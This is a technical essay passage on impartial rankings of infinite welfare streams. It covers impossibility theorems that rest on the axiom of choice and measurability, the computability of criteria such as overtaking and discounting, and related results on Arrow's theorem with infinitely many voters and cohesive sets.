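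A single unranked pair of streams, A and B, is easy to settle. Put A above B and add whatever transitivity then requires, so that every stream ranked at or above A is above every stream ranked at or below B. The enlarged ranking is consistent and keeps all the earlier strict rankings. But there are uncountably many unranked pairs, so even an infinite list can't contain them all, and settling them first, second, third and so on would always leave some out. Szpilrajn's 1930 extension lemma guarantees that a complete extension exists anyway, and its proof uses the axiom of choice.

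The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a function that picks one member from each. Sets of whole numbers don't require the axiom, because the rule "pick the smallest" works for all of them. The axiom matters when no such rule exists. A weaker principle, dependent choice, allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the one before. Zame notes that almost all of formal economics and classical analysis needs only dependent choice. It is enough, for instance, to prove that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence.

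### Why no formula assigns the values

Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no social welfare function W exists for Svensson's ranking, even if welfare can take only two values, 0 and 1. Finding such a function would have been one way to make the ranking usable. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2020) uses the same technique for a weaker Pareto condition. In its simplest form, the argument goes as follows.

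List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, …. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at position n if qₙ is less than r and a 0 otherwise. Let z(r) be the same stream with a single 0 changed to a 1. By strong Pareto, W(z(r)) is greater than W(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two values.

For any larger number s, the stream x(s) has a 1 wherever x(r) does and at infinitely many other positions, because there are infinitely many fractions between r and s. If the one extra 1 in z(r) is at a position where x(s) has a 0, a single swap moves it to a position where x(s) has a 1. Then z(r) is nowhere better than x(s) and is worse at infinitely many positions, so W(z(r)) is less than W(x(s)). The gap for r therefore lies entirely below the gap for s. Every gap contains a fraction, and since the gaps don't overlap, each real number between 0 and 1 would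 get a fraction of its own. That is impossible because the real numbers, unlike the fractions, cannot be listed.

A ranking can be explicit without having a social welfare function, though. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) gives the example of lexicographic order, which ranks pairs of real numbers by their first numbers and uses the second only if the first are equal. No real-valued function represents this order, but anyone can apply it. Basu and Mitra's theorem therefore left open whether anyone could describe a ranking like Svensson's in words. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could, even with weak Pareto in place of strong Pareto.

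### Zame's proof

Zame confirmed the conjecture using measure theory, which extends the ideas of length and probability to complicated sets. The axiom of choice implies that some sets of real numbers are non-measurable, meaning that they have no well-defined length. In 1970, Solovay showed that this result requires the full axiom, or something like it, by constructing a model of set theory in which the usual axioms and dependent choice hold but every set of real numbers is measurable. If a complete impartial ranking always produces a non-measurable set, no such ranking exists in Solovay's model, so proving that one exists requires more than the usual axioms and dependent choice.

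Zame's Theorem 2 establishes the first half of this. Suppose, for contradiction, that a complete ranking satisfying finite anonymity and weak Pareto is measurable. Draw two streams x and y at random, with the welfare at every position independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Because the ranking is measurable, x ranks above y with a definite probability p.

First, the streams x and y come from the same random process, so by symmetry each ranks above the other with the same probability p. The two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so p is at most ½.

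The second step uses the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law. Under this law, an event that depends on a sequence of independent draws from the same distribution has probability 0 or 1 if reordering finitely many draws doesn't affect it. For a fixed y, finite anonymity means that reordering finitely many terms of x doesn't affect whether x ranks above y, so this event has probability 0 or 1. That probability may depend on y, but not on the order of finitely many of y's terms, so applying the law again shows that it is 0 for almost every y or 1 for almost every y. So p is 0 or 1, and since it is at most ½, it must be 0. The two streams in almost every pair are therefore equally good, and some stream x* ties with almost every other stream.

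The third step shows that this contradicts weak Pareto. Consider the streams whose welfare is at most 1 − 1/4 at position 1, at most 1 − 1/16 at position 2, at most 1 − 1/64 at position 3 and so on. A random stream meets all these limits with probability ¾ × 15/16 × 63/64 × …, which is about 0.69. Zame's proof allows any limits for which the product exceeds ½. Let D be the set of streams that meet the limits and tie with x*. D also has probability about 0.69, because almost every stream ties with x*.

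Suppose we raise every stream in D slightly, by 1/8 at position 1, 1/32 at position 2, 1/128 at position 3 and so on. The limits leave enough room for this, so welfare never exceeds 1. Moving a set this way doesn't change its probability, so the raised streams also have probability 0.69. By weak Pareto, each raised stream is better than the stream it came from, and therefore better than x*, so it can't tie with x* and doesn't belong to D. The two sets are disjoint, but their probabilities add up to about 1.38, so the ranking can't be measurable.

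If welfare can only be 0 or 1, a shorter argument works, but it needs strong Pareto. A fair coin toss determines each term of a stream. The first two steps again produce a stream that ties with almost every other. Switching the first term of every stream in the tied set between 0 and 1 makes each stream better or worse, by strong Pareto, so none of the switched streams is in the original set. But switching the result of one fair coin toss doesn't change probabilities, so both sets have probability 1, which is impossible for disjoint sets.

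### Lauwers's proof

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion without using probability. By Ramsey's theorem, if one colours every pair of whole numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same holds for groups of any fixed finite size. It fails for infinite groups if one accepts the axiom of choice, because one can then colour the infinite sets of whole numbers so that every infinite set contains infinite subsets of both colours. The red sets in such a colouring form a non-Ramsey collection. Mathias proved in 1977 that no such collection exists in Solovay's model.

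Lauwers uses a complete ranking to construct a non-Ramsey set. The ranking has to satisfy finite anonymity and a condition between strong and weak Pareto, often called infinite Pareto, under which a stream ranks higher if it is nowhere worse and is better at infinitely many positions. Any infinite set of whole numbers n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < … defines two streams of 1s and 0s. The first stream has 1s from n₁ up to just before n₂, from n₃ up to just before n₄ and so on, and 0s elsewhere. The second has 1s from n₂ up to just before n₃, from n₄ up to just before n₅ and so on, and 0s elsewhere. The set counts as red if the second stream ranks higher, and blue otherwise.

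If the set contains all the whole numbers, the two streams are A and B. There are three cases, and in each of them removing some switching points changes the colour:

- If B ranks above A, the set is red. Remove the number 1. The first stream becomes B and the second becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which is A without its first 1. The first stream now ranks higher, so the smaller set is blue.
- If A ranks above B, the set is blue. Remove 1, 4 and 5. The second stream now has 1s at positions 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, …, and swapping positions 1 and 4 turns it into A. The first stream has 1s at 2, 6, 8, 10, …, so it is B with one 1 missing. The second stream ranks higher and the smaller set is red.
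- If A and B tie, the set is blue. Remove 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 and so on, as Dubey and colleagues do in their 2020 version of the proof. The first stream is now A with infinitely many 1s missing and the second is B with infinitely many added, so infinite Pareto puts the second ahead and the smaller set is red.

The same steps work for any other infinite set of switching points, although the second case may require removing more of them. Every infinite set therefore has an infinite subset of the opposite colour, so the red sets form a non-Ramsey collection. Lauwers recalls Hermann Weyl's remark that a non-constructive existence proof tells us there is a treasure but not where it is, and adds that in this case we also know nobody will ever find it.

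Zame's theorem is stronger than Lauwers's when welfare can be anything from 0 to 1, because it needs only weak Pareto. Lauwers's is stronger when welfare can only be 0 or 1, because it replaces strong Pareto with the weaker infinite Pareto. In 2011 Dubey determined exactly which sets of welfare levels allow an explicit ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity. The levels 1, 2, 3, … do, for example, because streams can be ranked by their lowest level, which stays the same when terms are rearranged and rises when every term does.

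### A correction, and what remains of "almost all"

Zame also makes a broader claim in Theorem 1, that any strict ranking that respects finite anonymity, whether or not it is complete or measurable, fails to rank almost all pairs of streams strictly. Greinecker and Nielsen show in a published correction that this is false. Their counterexample slightly modifies Svensson's construction so that two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. Any stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, so two random streams tie with probability zero, and almost every pair is strictly ranked.

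The mistake concerns inner measure, which is the largest measure of any measurable set that fits inside a given set. Zame correctly proves that the set of pairs in which x is better has inner measure zero, as does the set in which y is better. Zame then concludes that the two sets together also have inner measure zero. This doesn't follow, because two sets can each have inner measure zero and still fill almost the whole space together, as they do in the counterexample.

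The step is valid for measurable sets, because their inner measure equals their measure, and the probabilities of two exclusive events add up. The proof of Theorem 2 assumes measurability to derive a contradiction, so the proof and the results that depend on it still hold.

A weaker version of Theorem 1 also holds. If a ranking is measurable and respects finite anonymity, it strictly ranks almost no pairs of streams drawn at random from the same distribution. If it is also transitive and satisfies weak Pareto, almost all the remaining pairs are unranked. They can't mostly be ties, because the upward shift would produce the same contradiction as before.

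Overtaking, for example, fails to rank two such streams with probability 1, because the difference between their running totals is a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall, and so changes sign infinitely often. But "almost all" refers to two worlds drawn from the same distribution. If welfare averages 0.6 in one world and 0.5 in the other, the first world's lead grows steadily, and overtaking ranks it higher with probability 1. An agent choosing between policies will often face systematic differences like this, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the theorem is less damaging than it may seem.

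Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, prove a counterpart that uses topology instead of probability. They replace measurability with the Baire property, which a set has if it differs from an open set only by a topologically negligible part. If an impartial ranking satisfies strong Pareto and its strict part has the Baire property, that strict part covers only a topologically negligible set of pairs. A complete ranking of this kind therefore always involves a set without the Baire property. This version of the impossibility also needs one fewer assumption. Solovay's model depends on an additional assumption about very large infinite sets, but in 1984 Shelah constructed a model without it in which every set of real numbers has the Baire property.

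The same paper shows that these rankings need more of the axiom of choice than the irregular sets do. Some models of set theory contain non-measurable sets, non-Ramsey sets and sets without the Baire property, but no complete ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and infinite Pareto. A free ultrafilter, however, is always enough to define such a ranking from running totals.

### An explicit function for some welfare levels

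These impossibility results leave two ways to get an explicit complete ranking that is still impartial: weaken the Pareto condition or restrict the possible levels of welfare. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) do both in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*. Almost weak Pareto, which is slightly stronger than weak Pareto, requires that a stream rank above another if it is nowhere worse and is strictly better at all but finitely many positions. For example, it requires 1, 2, 2, 2, … to rank above 1, 1, 1, 1, …, whereas ranking streams by their lowest level makes these two equal.

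They prove that a social welfare function with this property and finite anonymity exists exactly when every non-empty set of possible welfare levels has a lowest or a highest member. Equivalently, no subset of the possible levels is ordered like the integers (…, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …). Any finite set of levels meets this condition, as do 1, 2, 3, … and −1, −2, −3, …, but the interval from 0 to 1 does not.

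Whether a set of levels is allowed does not depend on whether the levels are bounded. One allowed set consists of the levels 0, 1/6, 1/4, …, which rise towards 1/2, and the levels 1, 5/6, 3/4, …, which fall towards 1/2. The levels …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … are also between 0 and 1, but they are not allowed because they continue without end in both directions.

For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, the function first counts the 1s in each stream and ranks the stream with fewer higher. If both have the same finite number of 1s, the one with fewer 2s ranks higher, then the one with fewer 3s, and so on. If some level occurs infinitely often, the function ignores all the levels above it. Each stream thus has a profile, a list of counts in which every entry after the first ∞ is also ∞.

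Take these two streams:

x = 1, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3, …

y = 2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, …

Level 1 occurs once in both x and y. Level 2 occurs once in x and twice in y, and level 3 occurs infinitely often in both. The profiles are 1, 1, ∞, ∞, … for x and 1, 2, ∞, ∞, … for y, so x ranks higher.

To turn this order into numbers, Dubey and Laguzzi use as reference points all the profiles that consist of finitely many whole numbers followed by ∞ at every later entry. There are only countably many of these, so they can be numbered. The value of a stream is the sum of 1/2ˢ over every s for which its profile is at least as good as reference profile s. In the example, the profile of x is itself a reference profile. If it is number s, x gets the amount 1/2ˢ and y does not. Since x also gets every amount that y gets, its value is higher by at least 1/2ˢ.

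To see that the function satisfies almost weak Pareto, suppose x is nowhere worse than y and is strictly better from some position on. Let r be the lowest level that x takes from that position on. Then x is below r at only finitely many positions. y is below r at all of these positions too, and also at a later position where x equals r. So y has more terms below r than x does, and the first level at which their counts differ occurs less often in x. This argument needs a lowest level r, which may not exist if the levels can fall forever. For levels that only fall from a maximum, the function instead counts the highest level first and prefers more of it. For levels like those approaching ½ from both sides, it alternates between the highest and the lowest.

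The function has some attractive properties. Reordering infinitely many terms never changes a stream's value, and deleting the same first term from two streams never changes which ranks higher. Dubey and Mitra's earlier function for weak Pareto, a weighted average of the bottom and top of a stream's range of welfare, lacks the second property. It gives ½, ⅔, ¾, … and ½, ¾, ⅘, … the same value, because both start at ½ and approach 1. After deleting the initial ½ from both, it ranks the second stream higher.

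The new function's moral judgements are much harder to accept. It ranks 2, 2, 2, … above 1, 1000, 1000, 1000, …, because a single extra day at level 1 outweighs an infinite number of large gains. Most changes to a stream also leave its rank the same if the lowest level occurs infinitely often. For example, if the levels are 0 and 1, the streams 0, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, … tie, even though every second day is better in the latter. Almost weak Pareto allows this because infinitely many days don't improve.

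The table shows how the possibilities change as the Pareto condition weakens. In each row, finite anonymity holds, there are at least two welfare levels, and one of the two streams is nowhere worse than the other. The table draws on Dubey and Laguzzi's 2026 survey and the two papers by Dubey and colleagues.

| The stream must rank higher if it is better at … | Sets of levels that allow an explicit complete ranking |
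|---|---|
| one or more positions (strong Pareto) | none |
| infinitely many positions (infinite Pareto) | none |
| more than some fixed share of the first n positions, for infinitely many n | none |
| more than some fixed share of the first n positions, for all large n | finite sets |
| a share of the first n positions that approaches 100 percent | finite sets |
| all but finitely many positions (almost weak Pareto) | sets without a copy of the integers |
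| every position (weak Pareto) | sets without a copy of the integers |

In every row, the sets of welfare levels that allow an explicit ranking are the same as those that allow a social welfare function, so giving up numerical values doesn't make an explicit ranking any easier to find. In general the two can differ, as lexicographic order shows. A computer that stores welfare in a fixed number of bits has only finitely many levels, which is enough for the last four rows but doesn't help with the first three.

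### Definability and computation

Zame's last theorem makes "explicit description" precise. Solovay constructed a second model, in which the full axiom of choice holds but every set of real numbers that a formula can define is measurable, even if the formula refers to a particular real number and to infinite ordinal numbers. Complete impartial rankings exist in this model, but no formula defines one. So nobody can write down a definition and prove from the standard axioms that it gives a complete ranking with finite anonymity and weak Pareto for welfare between 0 and 1. The result has to mention proof because a complete ranking is definable under the stronger axioms that make a free ultrafilter definable.

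Even a fully explicit ranking such as Dubey and Laguzzi's may be useless to a machine, because applying it can require knowing whether the lowest level occurs infinitely often, which no program can determine in general.

How far the theorems limit a machine depends on how it receives the streams. If it reads arbitrary streams term by term, any ranking it could compute, even in the limit, is measurable, so by Zame's Theorem 2 the ranking can't be complete and also satisfy finite anonymity and weak Pareto. The theorem doesn't establish which incomplete rankings the machine could compute.

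If the machine instead receives a program for each stream, the theorems no longer apply. There are only countably many programs, so the streams they generate have probability zero in Zame's argument, and they supply too few real numbers r for Basu and Mitra's argument, which needs uncountably many. One can define a complete ranking of these streams without the axiom of choice. The construction starts with Svensson's partial ranking and goes through all pairs of stream-generating programs in a fixed order. Whenever a pair is still unranked, it puts the first stream above the second and adds whatever transitivity requires. The construction reaches every pair, so the resulting ranking is complete, and it satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. It also has a social welfare function, because fractions can represent any complete ranking of countably many things.

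This ranking is explicit, but a machine still can't compute it, because even starting the procedure requires knowing whether one program's output is at least as high as another's at every position. The ranking is also arbitrary, since whether A or B ranks higher depends on the order in which the programs are listed.

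## Ranking worlds described by programs

The complete ranking built by settling pairs of programs one at a time is explicitly defined, so the remaining obstacle is computing it. One can measure this obstacle by how much help a machine would need to carry out the construction.

### The cost of a complete ranking

To compare two programs, a machine has to repeat the construction up to the stage that settles the pair. It must determine which programs generate a stream, meaning that for every position there is a step at which the program outputs a number for that position. This is a Π₂ question, the negation of a Σ₂ question. The machine must also determine when Svensson's partial ranking places a stream x at or above a stream y, which it does if rearranging finitely many terms of x can make x at least as high as y at every position. For streams of whole numbers or fractions, this is a Σ₂ question.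 The pairs settled at earlier stages add no further difficulty, because there are only finitely many and the machine can check every chain of comparisons that runs through them.

A double halting oracle can answer every Σ₂ question, including those a halting oracle can't. This device, which nobody can build, determines whether a program stops even if the program itself uses a halting oracle. The search for the last day of rain was such a program. A machine with a double halting oracle could therefore compute the whole ranking, which puts an upper limit on how far the ranking is from being computable.

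### Comparing a world with an empty one

No ranking of worlds described by programs can be computable if it satisfies strong Pareto and treats identical worlds as equally good. Any program P defines a world with welfare 1 at position n if P stops at step n, and welfare 0 everywhere else. If P stops at step 5, the stream is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …, and strong Pareto ranks it above a stream of zeros. If P never stops, the two streams are identical and so equally good. A machine that could always compare such a world with the zero world would therefore solve the halting problem. A machine can find the welfare at any position n by running P for n steps, so the difficulty doesn't come from a faulty description of the world.

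This argument doesn't depend on impartiality. Discounted sums also satisfy strong Pareto, so no program can always compare them exactly, even though it can compute each sum to any precision. A single 1 doesn't change the long-run average, but the argument works for that too if the world has a 1 at every position after P stops. With the 1.4 percent discount rate used earlier, such a world is worth less than a millionth if P stops at step 1,000, on the scale where a constant stream of 1s is worth 1. A machine that only runs P can't distinguish that value from zero before step 1,000.

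Discounted comparisons are still limit computable when welfare has known bounds. A machine can start with the answer that the worlds are equally good, compute both discounted sums with increasing precision, and change its answer at most once, if the sums turn out to differ.

### Overtaking and other criteria

Overtaking is harder. Leike and Hutter define the hardness of a problem by whether a program can translate other problems into it. A Σ₂ problem is Σ₂-complete if a program can translate every other Σ₂ problem into it, which makes it as hard as a Σ₂ problem can be. The standard example is deciding whether a program Q that lists numbers, possibly forever, lists only finitely many different ones.

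To translate this problem into overtaking, construct a world whose running total after n positions is 0 if Q lists a new number at step n, and 1 otherwise. The welfare at each position is the change in the running total. Suppose Q lists new numbers at steps 3 and 6 and never again:

Running total: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, …

Welfare: 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0, …

The running total of the zero world is always 0. The constructed world therefore overtakes it if and only if the constructed world's total stays at 1 from some position on, which happens if and only if Q lists finitely many numbers. A program can write the description of this world from the text of Q, so a machine that could apply overtaking could answer every Σ₂ question. The argument doesn't require negative welfare, since adding 1 to every position of both worlds leaves the comparison unchanged.

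The more permissive version of overtaking that Lauwers uses is harder still. It requires x never to be behind from some time on, which is a Σ₂ condition, and to be ahead infinitely often, which is a Π₂ condition. If the running total is −1 whenever Q lists a new number and 1 otherwise, the world beats the zero world exactly if the list is finite. If the total is instead 1 whenever Q lists a new number and 0 otherwise, the world beats the zero world exactly if the list is infinite. So even a machine with a halting oracle could not confirm every correct "yes" under this version, nor every correct "no".

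Similar test worlds work for other criteria. In each row of the table, the test world beats the zero world if and only if Q lists finitely many numbers. In the examples, Q again lists new numbers only at steps 3 and 6.

| Criterion | Test world | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | running total is 0 at each new number, otherwise 1 | totals 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, … |
| Long-run average | welfare starts at 1 and halves at each new number | welfare 1, 1, ½, ½, ½, ¼, ¼, … |
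| Patient limit, with a margin | running total starts at 1 and halves at each new number | totals 1, 1, ½, ½, ½, ¼, ¼, … |
| Dubey and Laguzzi's explicit function | welfare is 0 at each new number, otherwise 1 | welfare 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, … |

If Q lists k numbers in total, welfare and its long-run average both settle at 1/2ᵏ. If Q never stops listing new numbers, the average goes to zero. This world is hard to rank only when the criterion is the long-run average. Its welfare is positive everywhere, so any criterion that satisfies weak Pareto ranks it above the zero world without further calculation.

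*The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) first characterises the average ranking on the class of streams whose averages converge. The comparison is just as hard within this class, because the average of the test world converges whatever Q does.

The patient limit in the table requires the discounted lead to stay above some positive margin. As the discount factor approaches 1, the discounted sum of the test world approaches the final level of its running total, which is positive only if Q's list is finite. When welfare has known bounds, the comparison is a Σ₂ problem because it holds if there are a positive margin and a δ₀ such that the discounted lead is at least the margin for every fraction δ between δ₀ and 1. Leike and Hutter prove in a lemma that whether one computable number is at least as large as another is a Π₁ question, so checking every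 δ does not raise the level of difficulty.

Dubey and Laguzzi's function ranks the last test world above the zero world only if level 0 occurs finitely often, so applying the function also requires answering a Σ₂-complete question.

### Guesses that never settle correctly

Σ₂-complete problems are not limit computable, so any machine that applies these criteria by revising its guesses will fail to settle on the right answer for some pairs of worlds. The same is true of every ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto, whether or not it ranks every pair of worlds.

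Suppose a machine receives two programs and produces a series of guesses about which of their worlds is better. Kleene's recursion theorem makes it possible to write two programs, F and G, that run this machine on their own texts. Each program computes the welfare at position n by running the machine for n steps and checking its latest guess. If the guess is that F's world is better, F outputs 0 and G outputs 1. Otherwise, including when the machine has guessed a tie or has not yet guessed, F outputs 1 and G outputs 0.

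If the machine settles on F's world, F's world contains only 0s from some position on and G's contains only 1s, so G's world is better and the machine is wrong. If it settles on any other answer, including "unranked", F's world contains only 1s from some position on and G's contains only 0s, so F's world is better and the machine is wrong again. The machine therefore either settles on a wrong answer or never settles.

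The argument's only assumption about value is that a world with welfare 1 at all but finitely many positions is better than a world with welfare 1 at only finitely many. Finite anonymity and almost weak Pareto together imply this. A finite rearrangement can move the 1s in the worse world to positions where the better world also has a 1. The better world is then nowhere worse, and it is higher at all but finitely many positions. Ranking by long-run average welfare gives the same order, although it violates almost weak Pareto.

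The argument does not apply to discounting, because discounting can rank a few early 1s above an endless series of later ones. Suppose F's world has 1s at the first 100 positions and 0s afterwards, and G's has 0s at the first 100 and 1s afterwards. At the 1.4 percent rate, F's world is worth about 0.75 and G's about 0.25. A machine using this rate can rank F's world higher by position 100, since later positions could not change the result. An impartial criterion ranks G's world higher, but nothing in the first 100 positions indicates this.

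Impartial criteria are therefore harder to compute than discounted ones. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal must be limit computable to guide practical research. Every impartial criterion considered so far fails this standard, as does AIXI in its usual form. But F and G are built to defeat one particular machine. The argument doesn't show that a machine will meet such pairs often, and many pairs, such as those made of repeating blocks, are easy to rank.

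The argument also implies that a machine with a halting oracle cannot compute any complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, because such a machine can answer only limit computable questions. A double halting oracle is enough to compute at least one such ranking.

### Infinite electorates

Voting theory has a closely related problem, with voters in place of positions in a stream and alternatives in place of worlds. A voting rule takes every voter's ranking of at least three alternatives and produces a complete, transitive social ranking. The rule satisfies unanimity if society prefers x to y whenever every voter does, and independence if the social ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters, any rule that meets both conditions has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences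 always become society's. Fishburn showed in 1970 that with infinitely many voters, a rule can meet both conditions without a dictator.

Kirman and Sondermann (1972) explained why in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*. A coalition is decisive if society prefers x to y whenever all its members do. Under any rule that meets Arrow's two conditions, the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, which is free if and only if the rule has no dictator.

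Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, gives a version of the proof that shows where the ultrafilter comes from. Suppose C and D are both decisive, and voters rank three alternatives as follows:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| in both C and D | z, x, y |
| only in C | x, y, z |
| only in D | y, z, x |
| in neither | y, x, z |

If coalitions C and D are both decisive, so is their overlap. Suppose everyone in C prefers x to y, everyone in D prefers z to x, and the voters in both coalitions are the only ones who prefer z to y. Because C and D are decisive, society prefers x to y and z to x, so by transitivity it prefers z to y. By independence, the overlap's preference for z over y prevails over everyone else's however voters rank x. A further argument extends this to every pair of alternatives.

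A similar argument shows that, for any coalition, either it or its complement is decisive. Suppose everyone in the coalition ranks y first, z second and x third, and everyone else ranks x first, y second and z third. By unanimity society prefers y to z, so it must either prefer y to x, as only the coalition does, or prefer x to z, as only the others do. With finitely many voters, we can keep dividing the decisive coalition until only one voter, the dictator, remains.

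Voting rules ignore how much better one alternative is than another, so they can rank worlds differently from hyperreal values based on running totals. Suppose A = 1, 0, 1, 0, … and B = 0, 1, 0, 1, …. A voting rule based on a free ultrafilter prefers A if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions and B if it contains the set of even positions, whereas the hyperreal values never rank B above A. Ultrafilter voting rules also violate strong Pareto, because they ignore an improvement for a single voter when everyone else is indifferent.

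Lewis first studied the problem using computability theory, in *An infinite version of Arrow's theorem in the effective setting* (1988). Lewis's "dictator" is weaker than Arrow's, because a different voter may determine the result each time the voters' rankings change. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, proved the stronger result that one voter is the dictator in every case. Mihara numbers the voters 0, 1, 2, …, and they could be members of future generations. For any two alternatives, programs must be able to identify the voters who prefer the first, those who prefer the second and those who are indifferent. If a machine given these programs can always compute the social preference, the rule is a dictatorship.

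The reason is the same as for free ultrafilters, which no program can apply without solving the halting problem. For any program P, there is a coalition made up of every voter n such that P has stopped by step n. A rule without a dictator always matches the preference of this coalition if and only if P eventually stops, so a program that could determine whether the coalition is decisive could also determine whether P stops.

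In *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, Mihara (1999) constructed a rule without a dictator that a machine with a double halting oracle could apply. The construction goes through a list of all computable coalitions and accepts each one as a "majority" if infinitely many of its voters also belong to every majority accepted so far. If the list starts with the even-numbered voters, the multiples of 3 and the odd-numbered voters, the first two coalitions become majorities. The third does not, because it shares no voters with the first. If the odd-numbered voters came first, they would be a majority instead of the even-numbered voters. The machine needs the oracle to determine whether each overlap is infinite.

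Mihara left open whether a single halting oracle would be enough. A version of the argument about F and G shows that it would not. Given a machine that guesses whether coalitions are majorities, one can write a program for a coalition that leaves out voter n exactly when the machine's latest guess after n steps is that the coalition is a majority. If the machine settles on "majority", the coalition has only finitely many members. If it settles on "not a majority", the coalition contains all but finitely many voters. Under a rule without a dictator, the machine is wrong in both cases. A double halting oracle is therefore enough for some of these voting rules and a single one is not enough for any, which is also true of the complete rankings of worlds.

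Mihara's construction also gives Ord's hyperreal theory an explicit ultrafilter for worlds described by programs. If welfare levels are fractions, the set of positions where x's running total exceeds y's is computable, so it is one of the coalitions on Mihara's list. The hyperreal values then give a complete ranking that agrees with overtaking whenever one stream overtakes the other. Unlike the ranking built pair by pair, this one also supports addition and expected values, but how it ranks A and B still depends on the order of the list.

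Another drawback, which Kirman and Sondermann call "invisible dictators", is that a very small share of the voters can be decisive. If the voters are grouped by their remainder on division by 1,024, exactly one of the 1,024 groups is decisive, and the same is true for any larger number of groups. Mihara defends such rules when each "voter" is a person in one possible state of the world, since the rule can then ignore unlikely states. This defence doesn't apply to future generations, because a generation's position in the list is no reason to ignore its welfare.

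Eastaugh uses reverse mathematics to determine which axioms these results need. This field measures a theorem's strength by finding axioms equivalent to it over a weak base theory, which corresponds roughly to computable mathematics. The base theory is enough to prove Arrow's theorem. Fishburn's theorem, when it covers all infinite sets of voters and all coalitions, is equivalent to the existence of a free ultrafilter on every infinite set, so it needs some form of the axiom of choice. For societies with countably many voters and coalitions, it is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, the principle that every set of whole numbers with a definition in the language of arithmetic exists. The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem on convergent subsequences has the same strength. Restricting Fishburn's theorem to these societies therefore removes the need for the axiom of choice but not for uncomputable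 sets.

Having fewer coalitions doesn't necessarily make a rule computable. Eastaugh describes a society that a single program can specify and that leaves out some computable coalitions, yet any rule for it without a dictator would solve the halting problem. A computable rule does exist if every coalition either is finite or leaves out only finitely many voters, and each coalition's description indicates which. The rule ranks one option above another when the coalition that prefers it leaves out only finitely many voters.

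### Cohesive sets

A single set of positions can also replace the ultrafilter. An infinite set C is cohesive if no set that a program can list divides it into two infinite parts. For example, all but finitely many members of C are odd, or all but finitely many are even. Similarly, all but finitely many members leave the same remainder when divided by 3, 4 or any other positive whole number. If a computable set is called "large" when it contains all but finitely many members of C, then the large sets satisfy all four conditions for a free ultrafilter, restricted to computable sets.

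Friedberg proved that for some cohesive sets C, a program can list every position that is not in C. The text of that program completely specifies C. Still, no program can decide which positions belong to C. If one could, a program could also list every second member of C, and that list would divide C into two infinite parts, which cohesiveness rules out. Dimitrov, Harizanov and colleagues (2026) use such sets as computable counterparts of ultrafilters in *On Cohesive Products of Fields*.

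One can then rank x above y if x has the higher running total at all but finitely many positions in C. For any two computable streams of fractions x and y, exactly one of three cases holds at all but finitely many positions in C: x has the higher total, y does, or the totals are equal. The ranking is therefore complete, and it satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity for the same reasons as hyperreal values do. A machine with a double halting oracle could apply the ranking by searching for a position after which one of the three cases holds at every later position in C. By the argument about F and G, a single halting oracle would not be enough.

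Cohesive sets also produce a number system, called a cohesive power. Each number is represented by a computable sequence of fractions, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree at all but finitely many positions in C. (The general definition also allows sequences with gaps, but Dimitrov and colleagues note that these add no new numbers if a program can list the positions outside C.) The sequence 1, 2, 3, … again represents an infinite number ω, and 1, ½, ⅓, … represents an infinitesimal. The system has only countably many numbers, and each is the value of some world that a program can describe, because the differences between successive terms of a computable sequence form a computable stream.

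Much of hyperreal arithmetic carries over to cohesive powers. In *Cohesive Powers of Structures*, Harizanov and Srinivasan (2023) cite a theorem of Dimitrov's that the original numbers and their cohesive power satisfy the same statements with up to two alternating quantifiers. These statements include the ordinary rules of addition, multiplication and order, and the rule that every nonzero number has a reciprocal. One can therefore add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare the values of worlds as before, and formulas such as ω(ω + 1)/2 for the world 1, 2, 3, … remain valid.

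The full transfer principle fails for cohesive powers. Feferman, Scott and Tennenbaum showed that no cohesive power of the whole numbers satisfies all of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A statement with three alternating quantifiers is true of the whole numbers but false in every cohesive power of them. The fractions with addition and multiplication also differ from their cohesive powers in some of the statements they satisfy.

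Full transfer still holds for structures in which a program can decide every first-order statement. One such structure is the fractions with only addition and order, which are what we need to add welfare and compare totals. Losing full transfer elsewhere is therefore a minor problem for the ranking itself, but it matters more for someone who wants to reason freely about infinite whole numbers, as Ord's theory allows.

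Thoralf Skolem had used a similar construction to build a non-standard version of arithmetic that preserved every true first-order statement. Dimitrov and colleagues explain that Skolem used all arithmetically definable sequences and an infinite set that no arithmetically definable set can divide into two infinite parts. Such a set can't itself be arithmetically definable, because every second member of it would then form a definable set that divides it in this way. Full transfer therefore requires a set outside the arithmetical hierarchy, which no finite number of nested halting oracles could compute.

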